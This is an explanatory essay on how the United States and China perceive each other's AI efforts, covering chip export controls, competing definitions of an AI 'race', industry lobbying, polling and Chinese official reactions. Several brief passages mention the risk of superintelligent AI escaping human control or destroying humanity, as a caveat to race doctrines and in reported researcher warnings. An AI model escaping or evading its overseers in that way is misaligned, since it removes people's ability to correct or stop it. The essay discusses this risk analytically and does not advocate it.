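# How the United States and China See Each Other's AI, and the Case for De-escalation

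## What are the United States and China competing over in AI, and what counts as misperception?

The United States and China have the two strongest artificial intelligence (AI) industries. Their companies build rival AI models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text, images and computer code and can then answer questions, write software or carry out tasks on a computer. Politicians, executives and journalists often describe this competition as a race. Many Americans believe that China is trying to build the most powerful AI before the United States does. Many Chinese believe that American restrictions and American talk of AI safety serve to hold China back. It matters whether these beliefs are accurate because both governments base trade and military policy on them.

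### Companies, models and chips

The best-known American developers are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also spend heavily on AI. China's leading developers include DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou; Alibaba, the shopping and cloud computing group that makes the Qwen models; and ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the Doubao chatbot. Moonshot and MiniMax are smaller Chinese firms with strong models. Huawei, the telecommunications company, sells cloud computing and puts AI into its phones.

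Most of the top American models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the model on computers it controls and customers pay to use it over the internet. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt the model. In *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), a podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings, David Edelman, who advised President Obama on technology, compared using a closed model to going to a restaurant and using an open one to getting the recipe. The comparison slightly overstates what open-weight models provide, because a company can publish the weights and still withhold the training data and methods used to make the model.

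The developer of a closed model charges for access and can cut a customer off. An open-weight model is free to download and spreads quickly, and its developer earns money from related services. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, noted in its March 2026 article *China is running multiple AI races* that Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Edelman reported that other American companies are uneasy about Chinese models but use them because they cost about 5% as much as American ones.

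Both kinds of model depend on advanced chips. Developers use the chips first to train a model, which means adjusting its weights over and over, and then to run it for customers. The computing power this takes is usually called "compute." American firms have built clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. By March 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion in AI spending for the year. The American company Nvidia is the leading supplier of AI chips.

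Export controls are government limits on selling technology abroad, and chips are where the United States has applied them to Chinese AI. The main rules date from 7 October 2022. As set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), a press release from the office of the US Commerce Department that runs the controls, they restrict several things at once:

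- the sale to China of certain high-performance chips, and of computers that contain them;
- the supply of parts for Chinese supercomputers;
- the sale of equipment to Chinese factories that make chips above a set level of sophistication;
- help from American citizens and companies to such factories without a licence.

The factory threshold for logic chips, which do calculations, covers modern transistor designs at 16 or 14 nanometres and below. Smaller numbers mean more advanced manufacturing. The thresholds for memory chips are 18 nanometres or less for DRAM, a computer's working memory, and 128 layers or more for NAND flash, which stores data. Applications for licences to supply Chinese-owned factories face a "presumption of denial", while officials decide case by case for factories owned by multinational companies.

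The rules have changed repeatedly since. In 2025 Washington allowed Nvidia to sell China a version of its older Hopper chips, and Beijing then limited imports to prioritise its own chip industry. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in its third quarter of 2026, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), but in November it said it was no longer shipping them. The controls also let Chinese companies rent time on top Nvidia chips that they could not legally buy, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. A rule of 16 November 2026 targets foreign data centres that serve such customers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also requires new licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia,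 Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on.

### Four finish lines

American officials seldom say what winning the AI race would mean. In a November 2025 executive order, President Trump declared that the country was "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI (text in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, 2025). Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Such phrases can refer to at least four different goals.

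One way to define the leader is as the country with the most capable AI model at a given moment, as measured by tests of skills such as mathematics and programming. Specialists call the most capable current models frontier models. American companies lead here, though estimates of their lead vary widely; Edelman mentioned three, six and eighteen months. This race also has no fixed finish line, because a new model can take first place within weeks.

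Another is the widest use, or diffusion, of AI in factories, hospitals, offices and homes. Much of Chinese policy promotes this. The government's "AI Plus" programme supports the use of AI in research, manufacturing, education and health care, and the current five-year plan makes robots and other machines that run on AI a target industry. Edelman thinks that power depends more on diffusion than on test scores, because even an excellent model changes little if it stays in a laboratory. Diffusion can also mean use abroad, where free Chinese models have done well. They have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

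Military advantage is a third meaning, and armies are already using the technology. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a paper from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, reports that in February 2026 an American system running partly on Anthropic's Claude helped planners select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. Some of the loudest advocates of the race have military advantage in mind. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Alex Karp, head of the military software company Palantir, saying of AI that "we have to dominate". Alexandr Wang, then at the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that the country quickest to build new technology into its fighting forces wins. Both companies won lucrative Pentagon contracts, which is a reason to check their claims, though not to dismiss them. By Wang's criterion, integrating AI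 well into the military matters at least as much as having a good model.

Scholars are warier of the phrase "arms race". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It finds that researchers tend to agree that the competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, but accept that it could include an arms race in military AI.

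The remaining finish line is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as capable people. Several American laboratories say their purpose is to build one or both. People who fear losing this race usually assume that the first country to get there would gain an advantage no rival could undo. That assumption makes this the most alarming sense of "race". But there is no agreed test for whether anyone has built either one. Edelman said in June 2026 that "we're not gonna get some big memo", and that one could argue a form of AGI already exists.

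In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. The November chip rule therefore refers to "advanced SI models". A reader in Beijing who took the term in its older sense could conclude that Washington was regulating superintelligence, when it was regulating ordinary AI under a new name.

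A country can be ahead on one of these goals and behind on another. The United States leads the world in AI innovation but ranks 21st in adoption, according to Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*. In the second quarter of 2026, 33.0% of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 70.1% of people in the United Arab Emirates, in Microsoft figures reported by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

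Even so, China is not necessarily ahead in use. An earlier Microsoft count, reported in THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), put the United States at 26.3% and China at 15.4%. Microsoft bases these estimates largely on activity on Windows computers, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that coverage of parts of China is limited, so the Chinese figure may be far off. It also doesn't measure AI in factories or cars, where Chan thinks China is moving faster.

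Experts disagree on whether "race" is a fair word. Chan said on the podcast that it "flattens everything". Edelman said American politicians use it largely to justify, after the fact, policies they already want, and thought the idea was more deeply built into Chinese policy. Späth disagrees, arguing that the contest between the two countries is "genuinely first-past-the-post" and that the best models, the most compute and the most talent will do much to decide which of them dominates the world. But Späth also observes that open models have regularly closed the gap to the frontier within months. If that continues, being first with any one model matters little, and the case for a single decisive finish line depends on superintelligence or a lasting advantage in chips.

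### What counts as misperception

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis examined how leaders form their views of other states and where they typically go wrong, for instance by overestimating their own influence. His later article, *War and Misperception* (1988), used the word "misperception" broadly, to cover "inaccurate inferences, miscalculations of consequences, and misjudgments about how others will react" to a policy. Between two rivals, a misperception is a belief about the other side's abilities, intentions or reactions that the available evidence does not support.

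Jervis pointed out that one can judge a belief by how things turned out or by whether it was reasonable given the evidence available at the time, and that the two tests often give different results. In the 1930s the British official Robert Vansittart concluded early that Hitler's Germany would rearm as fast as possible to overturn the existing order. He was right, but it is not clear that he reasoned better, or had more evidence, than the colleagues who disagreed. Judging by outcomes is even harder when a belief is about probabilities, because a rival that turns out to be peaceful does not refute the claim that it was probably aggressive. The evidence test is more useful for AI, since most of the outcomes in dispute have not happened yet.

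Errors about what a rival can do are the easiest to check. DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3, both since superseded, on difficult reasoning tasks, probably with far less compute. (Training on the outputs of American models, known as distillation, may explain part of this.) An American who assumed that chip controls had left Chinese companies unable to build competitive models would therefore be wrong. It is just as easy to overestimate a rival. Wang also told Congress that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. That would be badly wrong as a description of total spending in 2026, given the sums American companies have announced and Chan's judgement that Chinese firms have less money.

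Errors about what a rival wants are harder to settle. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are aiming to use AI as a tool, not to build AGI. If he is right, Americans who see every Chinese data centre as a step towards superintelligence have misread the aim. It would also be wrong to conclude that nobody in China wants AGI, since DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, both talk about it. Jervis noted that people tend to blame a wrong prediction on the other side's motives when they may have misjudged its circumstances. For example, Chinese companies focus on efficient models partly because they cannot buy enough chips, even though this focus looks like a strategic choice.

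The last kind of error is misjudging how a rival will read one's own actions. The Commerce Department presented the October 2022 controls as "targeted updates" to keep chips from China's military and security services. Yet the American law firm Covington, in *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), described them as part of a "new approach to technology containment". An official in Washington who expected Beijing to accept the narrower description would have misjudged the reaction. In an older case from Hatz's review, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities everywhere under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, on one scholarly reading, because it saw the proposal as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent.

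Underestimating a rival is as much a misperception as exaggerating the danger from it. Jervis noted that both overestimates and underestimates of hostility have led to war. The politicians who tried to appease Hitler misread him, and Hitler doubted in the summer of 1939 that Britain would fight. A reassuring account of Chinese AI therefore needs as much evidence as an alarming one.

Two states can also fear each other without either making a mistake of this kind. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the second responds in kind. For example, Washington might limit chip sales purely to protect its soldiers. Beijing, unsure of the motive and now short of chips, might then fund its own chip industry. American planners would see a rival building up its strength and tighten the limits, leaving both governments with more to worry about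 even though each had acted defensively.

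## How did Americans come to see Chinese AI as the rival in a race?

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Much of it was ordinary industrial policy, including a target of one trillion yuan for the size of the AI industry and calls for new laws and ethical rules, but American defence circles took it as a challenge. Transformer quotes a sponsored article in The Atlantic in which the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS placed the United States "at the precipice of another defining moment in history", in a contest at least as consequential as the space race.

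According to New Yorker reporting cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that same year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a reference to the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Altman said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

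Mark Zuckerberg used the rivalry to argue against regulation. In 2018 the Senate questioned him about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He told the senators that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors working under different rules.

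### From a commission to the chip controls

The National Security Commission on AI, set up by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, gave the idea official standing. Many of its members came from the technology industry. In its final report in 2021, quoted in the foreign policy magazine Responsible Statecraft, the commission said that without action the United States would "likely lose its leadership position in AI to China in the next decade". It asked for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Halfway through that decade, American companies still have the best models. This doesn't settle whether the commission was right, because Washington has since taken much of the kind of action that the forecast assumed it wouldn't.

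Some of the people behind the October 2022 chip controls came from the same circle. Jason Matheny, for example, had studied threats to human survival at Oxford and worked at the commission before joining the White House science office. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo, who analyses Chinese technology policy, writes that American policy circles worried in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI. He says they then focused on the worry that China, as an authoritarian state, might misuse AI or reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages" from it.

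After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more officials began to take AGI seriously. The case for getting there first became widely known in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay called "Situational Awareness". Aschenbrenner thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this way of thinking the "dominance doctrine" and set out its steps:

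- AI systems become good enough to do most AI research, so progress speeds up and even a small lead keeps growing.
- The leader uses its AI to develop new weapons and defences, such as drone swarms, much better hacking tools and missile shields that could stop a nuclear attack.
- The leader can then disarm its rivals, or force them to halt their AI programmes, at little cost to itself.

If all of this is true, the race has an end and coming second is worth very little. But each step is open to doubt. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and other analysts who think espionage would soon erase any lead. The doctrine also assumes that whoever builds a superintelligence can control it.

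Aschenbrenner called for a trillion dollars' worth of computing and power infrastructure to beat China. He also proposed offering Beijing a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. America would share the peaceful benefits and stay out of China's affairs, and in return China would accept limits on the spread of the technology.

### The call for an AGI Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, turned this into a formal proposal. The first of the 32 recommendations in its annual report of 19 November 2024 was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Pentagon would also have a role in the plan, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

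The report ran to nearly 800 pages and discussed Chinese technology at length. It judged the two countries "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. It also described Beijing's wish to lead in AI and its efforts to protect the industry from American restrictions. But it gave no evidence that the Chinese government was trying to build AGI, a term that appears only in the passages recommending the American programme. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners and an adviser to the head of Palantir, nonetheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

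The report was carelessly drafted in places. In one sentence, the commissioners defined AGI both as AI at least as good as people in every area of thought and as AI that would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. Those are very different goals for a crash programme. The report also referred to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the programme, gave a better argument in an interview with Axios (2025). Kuiken had told colleagues to expect to be "surprised at how advanced China is" at any moment, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China had pulled ahead. This argument treats the programme as a precaution, so it doesn't require proof that China is racing. DeepSeek's success in January 2025, two months after the report, seemed to bear out the warning about surprise, but it showed Americans what a Chinese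 company could do and did not reveal a state programme to build AGI. And if the possibility of a surprise is enough to justify a crash programme, no evidence about China could count against one.

When asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged "risks along the way" but said most people would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese one. In making this comparison, Kuiken assumed that one of the two governments would be in control.

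### A different finish line under Trump

President Trump kept the idea of a race but changed the goal from superintelligence to diffusion. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, opened by saying that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It called for removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially the military. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction". David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, said that winning meant the world running on American technology "rather than China's". Phenomenal World (2025), a journal of political economy, describes the new priority as exporting the whole American "stack" of chips, data storage and models.

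China remained the usual reason for caution about AI rules. In 2026 Trump postponed an executive order on AI, saying it might hurt the country's ability to compete with China, and signed a similar one less than two weeks later, according to an article posted by Senator Banks's office (2026). The signed order asked, but did not require, companies to share advanced models with the government before release.

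In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development. Altman, in a marked change from his position in 2017, backed the call and said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Trump responded on 14 September with a series of social media posts (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He wrote of a conspiracy against AI and data centres and added that "the only one that is happy about it is China" (quoted in Chitwood, *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown*, 2026). He also wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall et al.). Trump was now using the idea of a race with China against some of the executives who had helped to spread it.

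### What companies asked for

The main study of how the industry used the story of a race with China is *When the chips are down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Lu summarised it in Transformer, which Hashim edits. The argument rests on documents and public statements, including newspaper advertisements, industry white papers, congressional testimony and companies' submissions to the government. Lu compares what executives said about China with what their companies wanted at the time, and traces people and money moving between companies, foundations and government.

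Military suppliers wanted contracts, and Palantir and Scale AI won ones worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively while they were warning about China. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The timing fits the study's argument, though the Pentagon might have bought more AI without the warnings.

Other companies wanted lighter regulation. In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill to make developers test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them, which Lu describes as the first American proposal of its kind. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. It is hard to judge how much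 the campaign influenced him, since opponents made many other arguments too.

The same argument has since reached a national audience. The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race in 2025, and its head said that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead. OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google's milder submission described a "global AI competition" that policy would decide. By 2026 industry allies were also citing China to counter people who objected to data centres near their homes. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto,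 2026) cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a threat.

Other research suggests that China was one theme among several. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 and finds a broader "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies advance the country's values and interests simply by building AI. An IBM executive asked senators for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI to avoid hindering innovation, an argument that does not depend on China. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* found that the most common industry narratives were that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape.

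American companies disagreed about what policy the race called for. Anthropic has argued for tighter chip controls to keep China from building powerful AI first. Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and said America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Sacks sided with Nvidia, arguing that Chinese AI running on American chips is better for the United States than China building its own. These positions depend partly on different ideas of what winning means. If it means building superintelligence first, every chip sold to China helps the rival. But if it means that the world depends on American technology, refusing to sell leaves the market to Huawei. Each position also suits the company that holds it, because Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

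### Does self-interest make the story false?

The fact that many people have profited from the race story does not prove it false. Nvidia and Anthropic both gain from their views on chip sales, and those views contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong, but the other may still be right. Self-interest does make a statement weaker evidence. If a company would warn about China whether or not China was racing, its warning is very little evidence of a race, and a listener has to look for evidence elsewhere.

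In June 2026 OpenAI reported that actors in China had used its models in influence operations aimed at the American debate over AI (Rosen, 2026, *How China Is Meddling in America’s AI Debate*). The report links opposition to data centres with Beijing, which is convenient for OpenAI because it needs data centres, but it may also be true. OpenAI can see how people use its models, and outsiders could check the accounts and posts it identifies. The existence of those accounts doesn't show whether their posts changed anyone's mind about a data centre.

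Critics of the race story have interests too. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, was previously called Open Philanthropy. Under that name it gave $30 million to OpenAI and paid for work at two of the think tanks that Lu identifies as influences on the chip controls. Transformer discloses these ties, which don't refute Lu's article any more than Palantir's contracts refute Palantir's warnings.

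Many people who spread the story seem to have believed it. Matheny had worked on catastrophic risks before there was much money in AI. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund and bet on his own forecast by investing in energy, chips and data centres. It grew to $45 billion before collapsing in late July 2026, according to Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026), a hostile essay in a socialist magazine. The profits gave Aschenbrenner a reason to promote the essay, but a bet of that size also suggests that he meant it. (The collapse says almost nothing about China, since funds fail for many reasons.)

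Alexandr Wang is harder to categorise. In January 2025 he took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Two months later he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which warned that destabilising advances in AI could "raise the odds of great-power conflict". He would have had little reason to co-write that paper if he saw the race purely as a sales pitch.

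Opponents of SB 1047 needed voters to accept both that China was a serious competitor and that safety testing would give China the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on a widely read blog, accepts the first claim but rejects the second. It agrees that it matters a great deal who leads, then compares the two countries' computing power, models and applications and concludes that safety rules would make so little difference that "even the sign is uncertain", meaning they might help as easily as hurt. A company's strongest interest is in persuading people that the race is a reason not to regulate it, and that claim needs evidence beyond the existence of a race.

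### What American voters think

Americans are more worried about China's position in AI than the evidence on frontier models justifies. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026 and asked which country was more advanced in developing AI. Of these, 36% said China, 12% said the United States, 18% said the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure. More Republicans than Democrats put the United States ahead (17% against 9%), but in both parties more people chose China. People who used AI chatbots were no less likely than others to choose China. American companies lead at the frontier, so the most common answer is wrong by that measure. However, the question did not define "more advanced", and someone thinking of factory robots could reasonably choose China.

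Despite the belief that China is ahead, only 43% of Americans in the same survey said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI. Another 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. The share who said extremely or very important was 56% among people aged 65 and over, but 26% among those under 30. An earlier survey, described in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, found that support for American leadership was stronger among people more familiar with AI, even after accounting for sex, education and age.

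When pollsters ask American voters to choose between AI safety and keeping the lead in AI, most usually choose safety. The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026, and a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if that might mean giving up the lead over China. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports these results without giving the percentages. In the firm's earlier poll of 2,299 registered voters, on 23–28 March 2025, a majority also chose stricter rules over global competitiveness. But when they didn't have to choose, most voters in that poll supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress.

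Some of the polling comes from groups with an interest in the results. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, which represents musicians, actors and writers whose work AI threatens. The AI Policy Institute favours regulating advanced AI, but its poll, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), is more informative because the pollsters varied the wording and paired most options with the strongest objection to them. They questioned 1,007 likely voters online on 10–11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. Support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings.

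Wording still made a big difference on particular policies. In the same poll, the AI Policy Institute found that 57% would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would if the alternative came with mandatory safeguards. Questions about China can also leave out a middle option by making people choose between regulating AI and leading in it, though many voters may doubt that the two conflict.

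Some evidence suggests that the China argument weakens support for regulation. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, a plurality of Americans thought Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to their safety than rapid development at home. The project concluded that the threat from China could soften support for restrictions, although only a minority still preferred rapid development.

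A direct test would show the race argument to a random half of respondents and then ask everyone the same question about regulation. An early survey experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* came fairly close by testing messages about a US-China arms race. The researchers concluded that warnings about such a race need to explain the policy trade-offs. They also cautioned that exaggerating China's abilities could worsen tensions, and recommended further studies of how public opinion changes when people receive accurate information about both countries' AI.

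## How do Chinese officials, companies and the public see American AI?

Chinese opinion of American AI varies by group. Ministries state the government's position in careful language. State newspapers keep to the Communist Party's general line but are often ruder than the ministries. Researchers at Chinese companies follow American work closely and argue about it online. The wider public's views are the hardest to gauge, partly because censors delete some of what people write.

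Most of these groups responded to an American essay in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Amodei also asked the American government to tighten its chip controls on China. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the call to slow down.

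### What the ministries said

Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded on 14 September, telling reporters that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to the state news agency Xinhua (*Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). In English, this sounds like a rejection of warnings about AI.

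Judging by the Chinese wording, Guo may well have been dismissing fear of China rather than fear of AI, though a reader who saw only the English could not have known that. In Yicai's *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026), he objects to people spreading "threat narratives" in answer to a question about American companies that describe Chinese AI as a threat. Sputnik's *中國外交部：散播各種威脅敘事只會干擾人工智能全球治理進程* (2026) gives a fuller version of the question, in which the reporter mentioned both the call to slow down and the claim that a Chinese lead could endanger American security.

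Bloomberg asked China's Foreign Ministry to clarify. According to the ministry's official transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026* (2026), Guo said that China takes AI's "inherent and secondary risks" seriously and wants stronger safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control". He pointed to a new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the authorities had released the day before. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), Guo also said in the same answer that no country or company could solve the problem alone and that the United Nations should be the main channel for global rules. He did not say whether China would slow down if American companies did.

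On 8 September three American security agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson said that distillation was common practice, that American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and that Washington wanted to keep a monopoly on computing power. The spokesperson threatened countermeasures but also offered talks. The ministry did not discuss Anthropic's more specific allegation from earlier in the year, reported by the news site Semafor, that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to question Claude more than 16 million times.

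In the full Chinese text, *商务部新闻发言人就美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告答记者问* (2026), the spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce also said that by using its security agencies, Washington was tying the interests of individual companies and investors to national security. The spokesperson accused some American AI companies of abusing their market position by putting broad geographical limits in their user agreements.

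*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) presents the commerce ministry's remarks as a reply to Amodei and says the ministry treated an executive's blog post as White House policy. But the ministry made those remarks three days before Amodei's post appeared. The mistake makes the Chinese government seem angrier about the slowdown proposal than it was in its statements.

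### What the Global Times said

The Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, was much blunter than either ministry. Its editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The newspaper said Amodei's true agenda was to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to keep China out of global AI governance. It still treated losing control of AI as a real risk, and warned that excluding China would increase it.

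Global Times also ran a news report, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), in which three experts explained why they distrusted the essay. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms policy commentator, said Amodei contradicted himself by admitting that global pacing would need China's cooperation while proposing to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Anthropic wanted protection from cheap Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, argued that a company gains value and political influence when people believe its product will decide the future of civilisation. Liu also said the long-term risks deserved serious attention.

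Western critics say much of this too, and the suspicion that safety talk is a sales pitch is common in both Silicon Valley and Beijing. The reporters quoted the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who wrote that Amodei wanted to concentrate economic and technological power in Anthropic. They also cited similar doubts from the BBC and The Atlantic.

The Global Times doesn't object to every American warning about AI. On 10 September, two days before the essay, it relayed an Axios report that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The article, translated in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026), also reported the researchers' view that the danger was not yet imminent but that the technology was moving faster than expected. The newspaper became hostile when Amodei combined such warnings with measures against China.

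State publications also carry views that don't treat the rivalry as an American plot. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Edemilson Paraná, 2026), an opinion piece in the state magazine Beijing Review, argues that American restrictions and Chinese self-reliance feed each other without either side wanting escalation. Paraná was an outside contributor, so the editors probably had more freedom than they would have in an editorial.

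### Why a call to slow down looked like containment

Amodei's words explain much of the reaction. He asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", to prevent smuggling, and to cut off remote access to data centres abroad. He wrote that, if this went well, it would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". A Chinese reader could conclude from these statements alone that Amodei wanted to hold China back.

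A general slowdown can also favour whoever is ahead when it begins. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. On one reading, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for much the same reason. Amodei's proposal was even easier to reject, because it would have used chip controls to slow China whether or not China agreed to anything.

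Anthropic already had a bad reputation in China. In May it had published a policy paper with two scenarios for 2028, including one in which the United States kept a lead of 12 to 24 months. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, complained that Anthropic had urged Washington to slow China down instead of arguing for dialogue. In late June Anthropic accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fake accounts for more than 28 million exchanges with Claude. *异教徒Anthropic，与全世界结仇* (2026), published in July by the Chinese technology site TMTPost, said that no other AI company had attracted as much abuse that year.

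Americans and Chinese also tend to interpret warnings about superintelligence differently. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Americans fit every safety incident into a story about whether AGI is close, while China's leaders have not been drawn in the same way to the conclusion that it is. Someone who doesn't expect AGI soon will find it harder to believe that fear of AGI explains a proposal to restrict chips, and may look for another motive.

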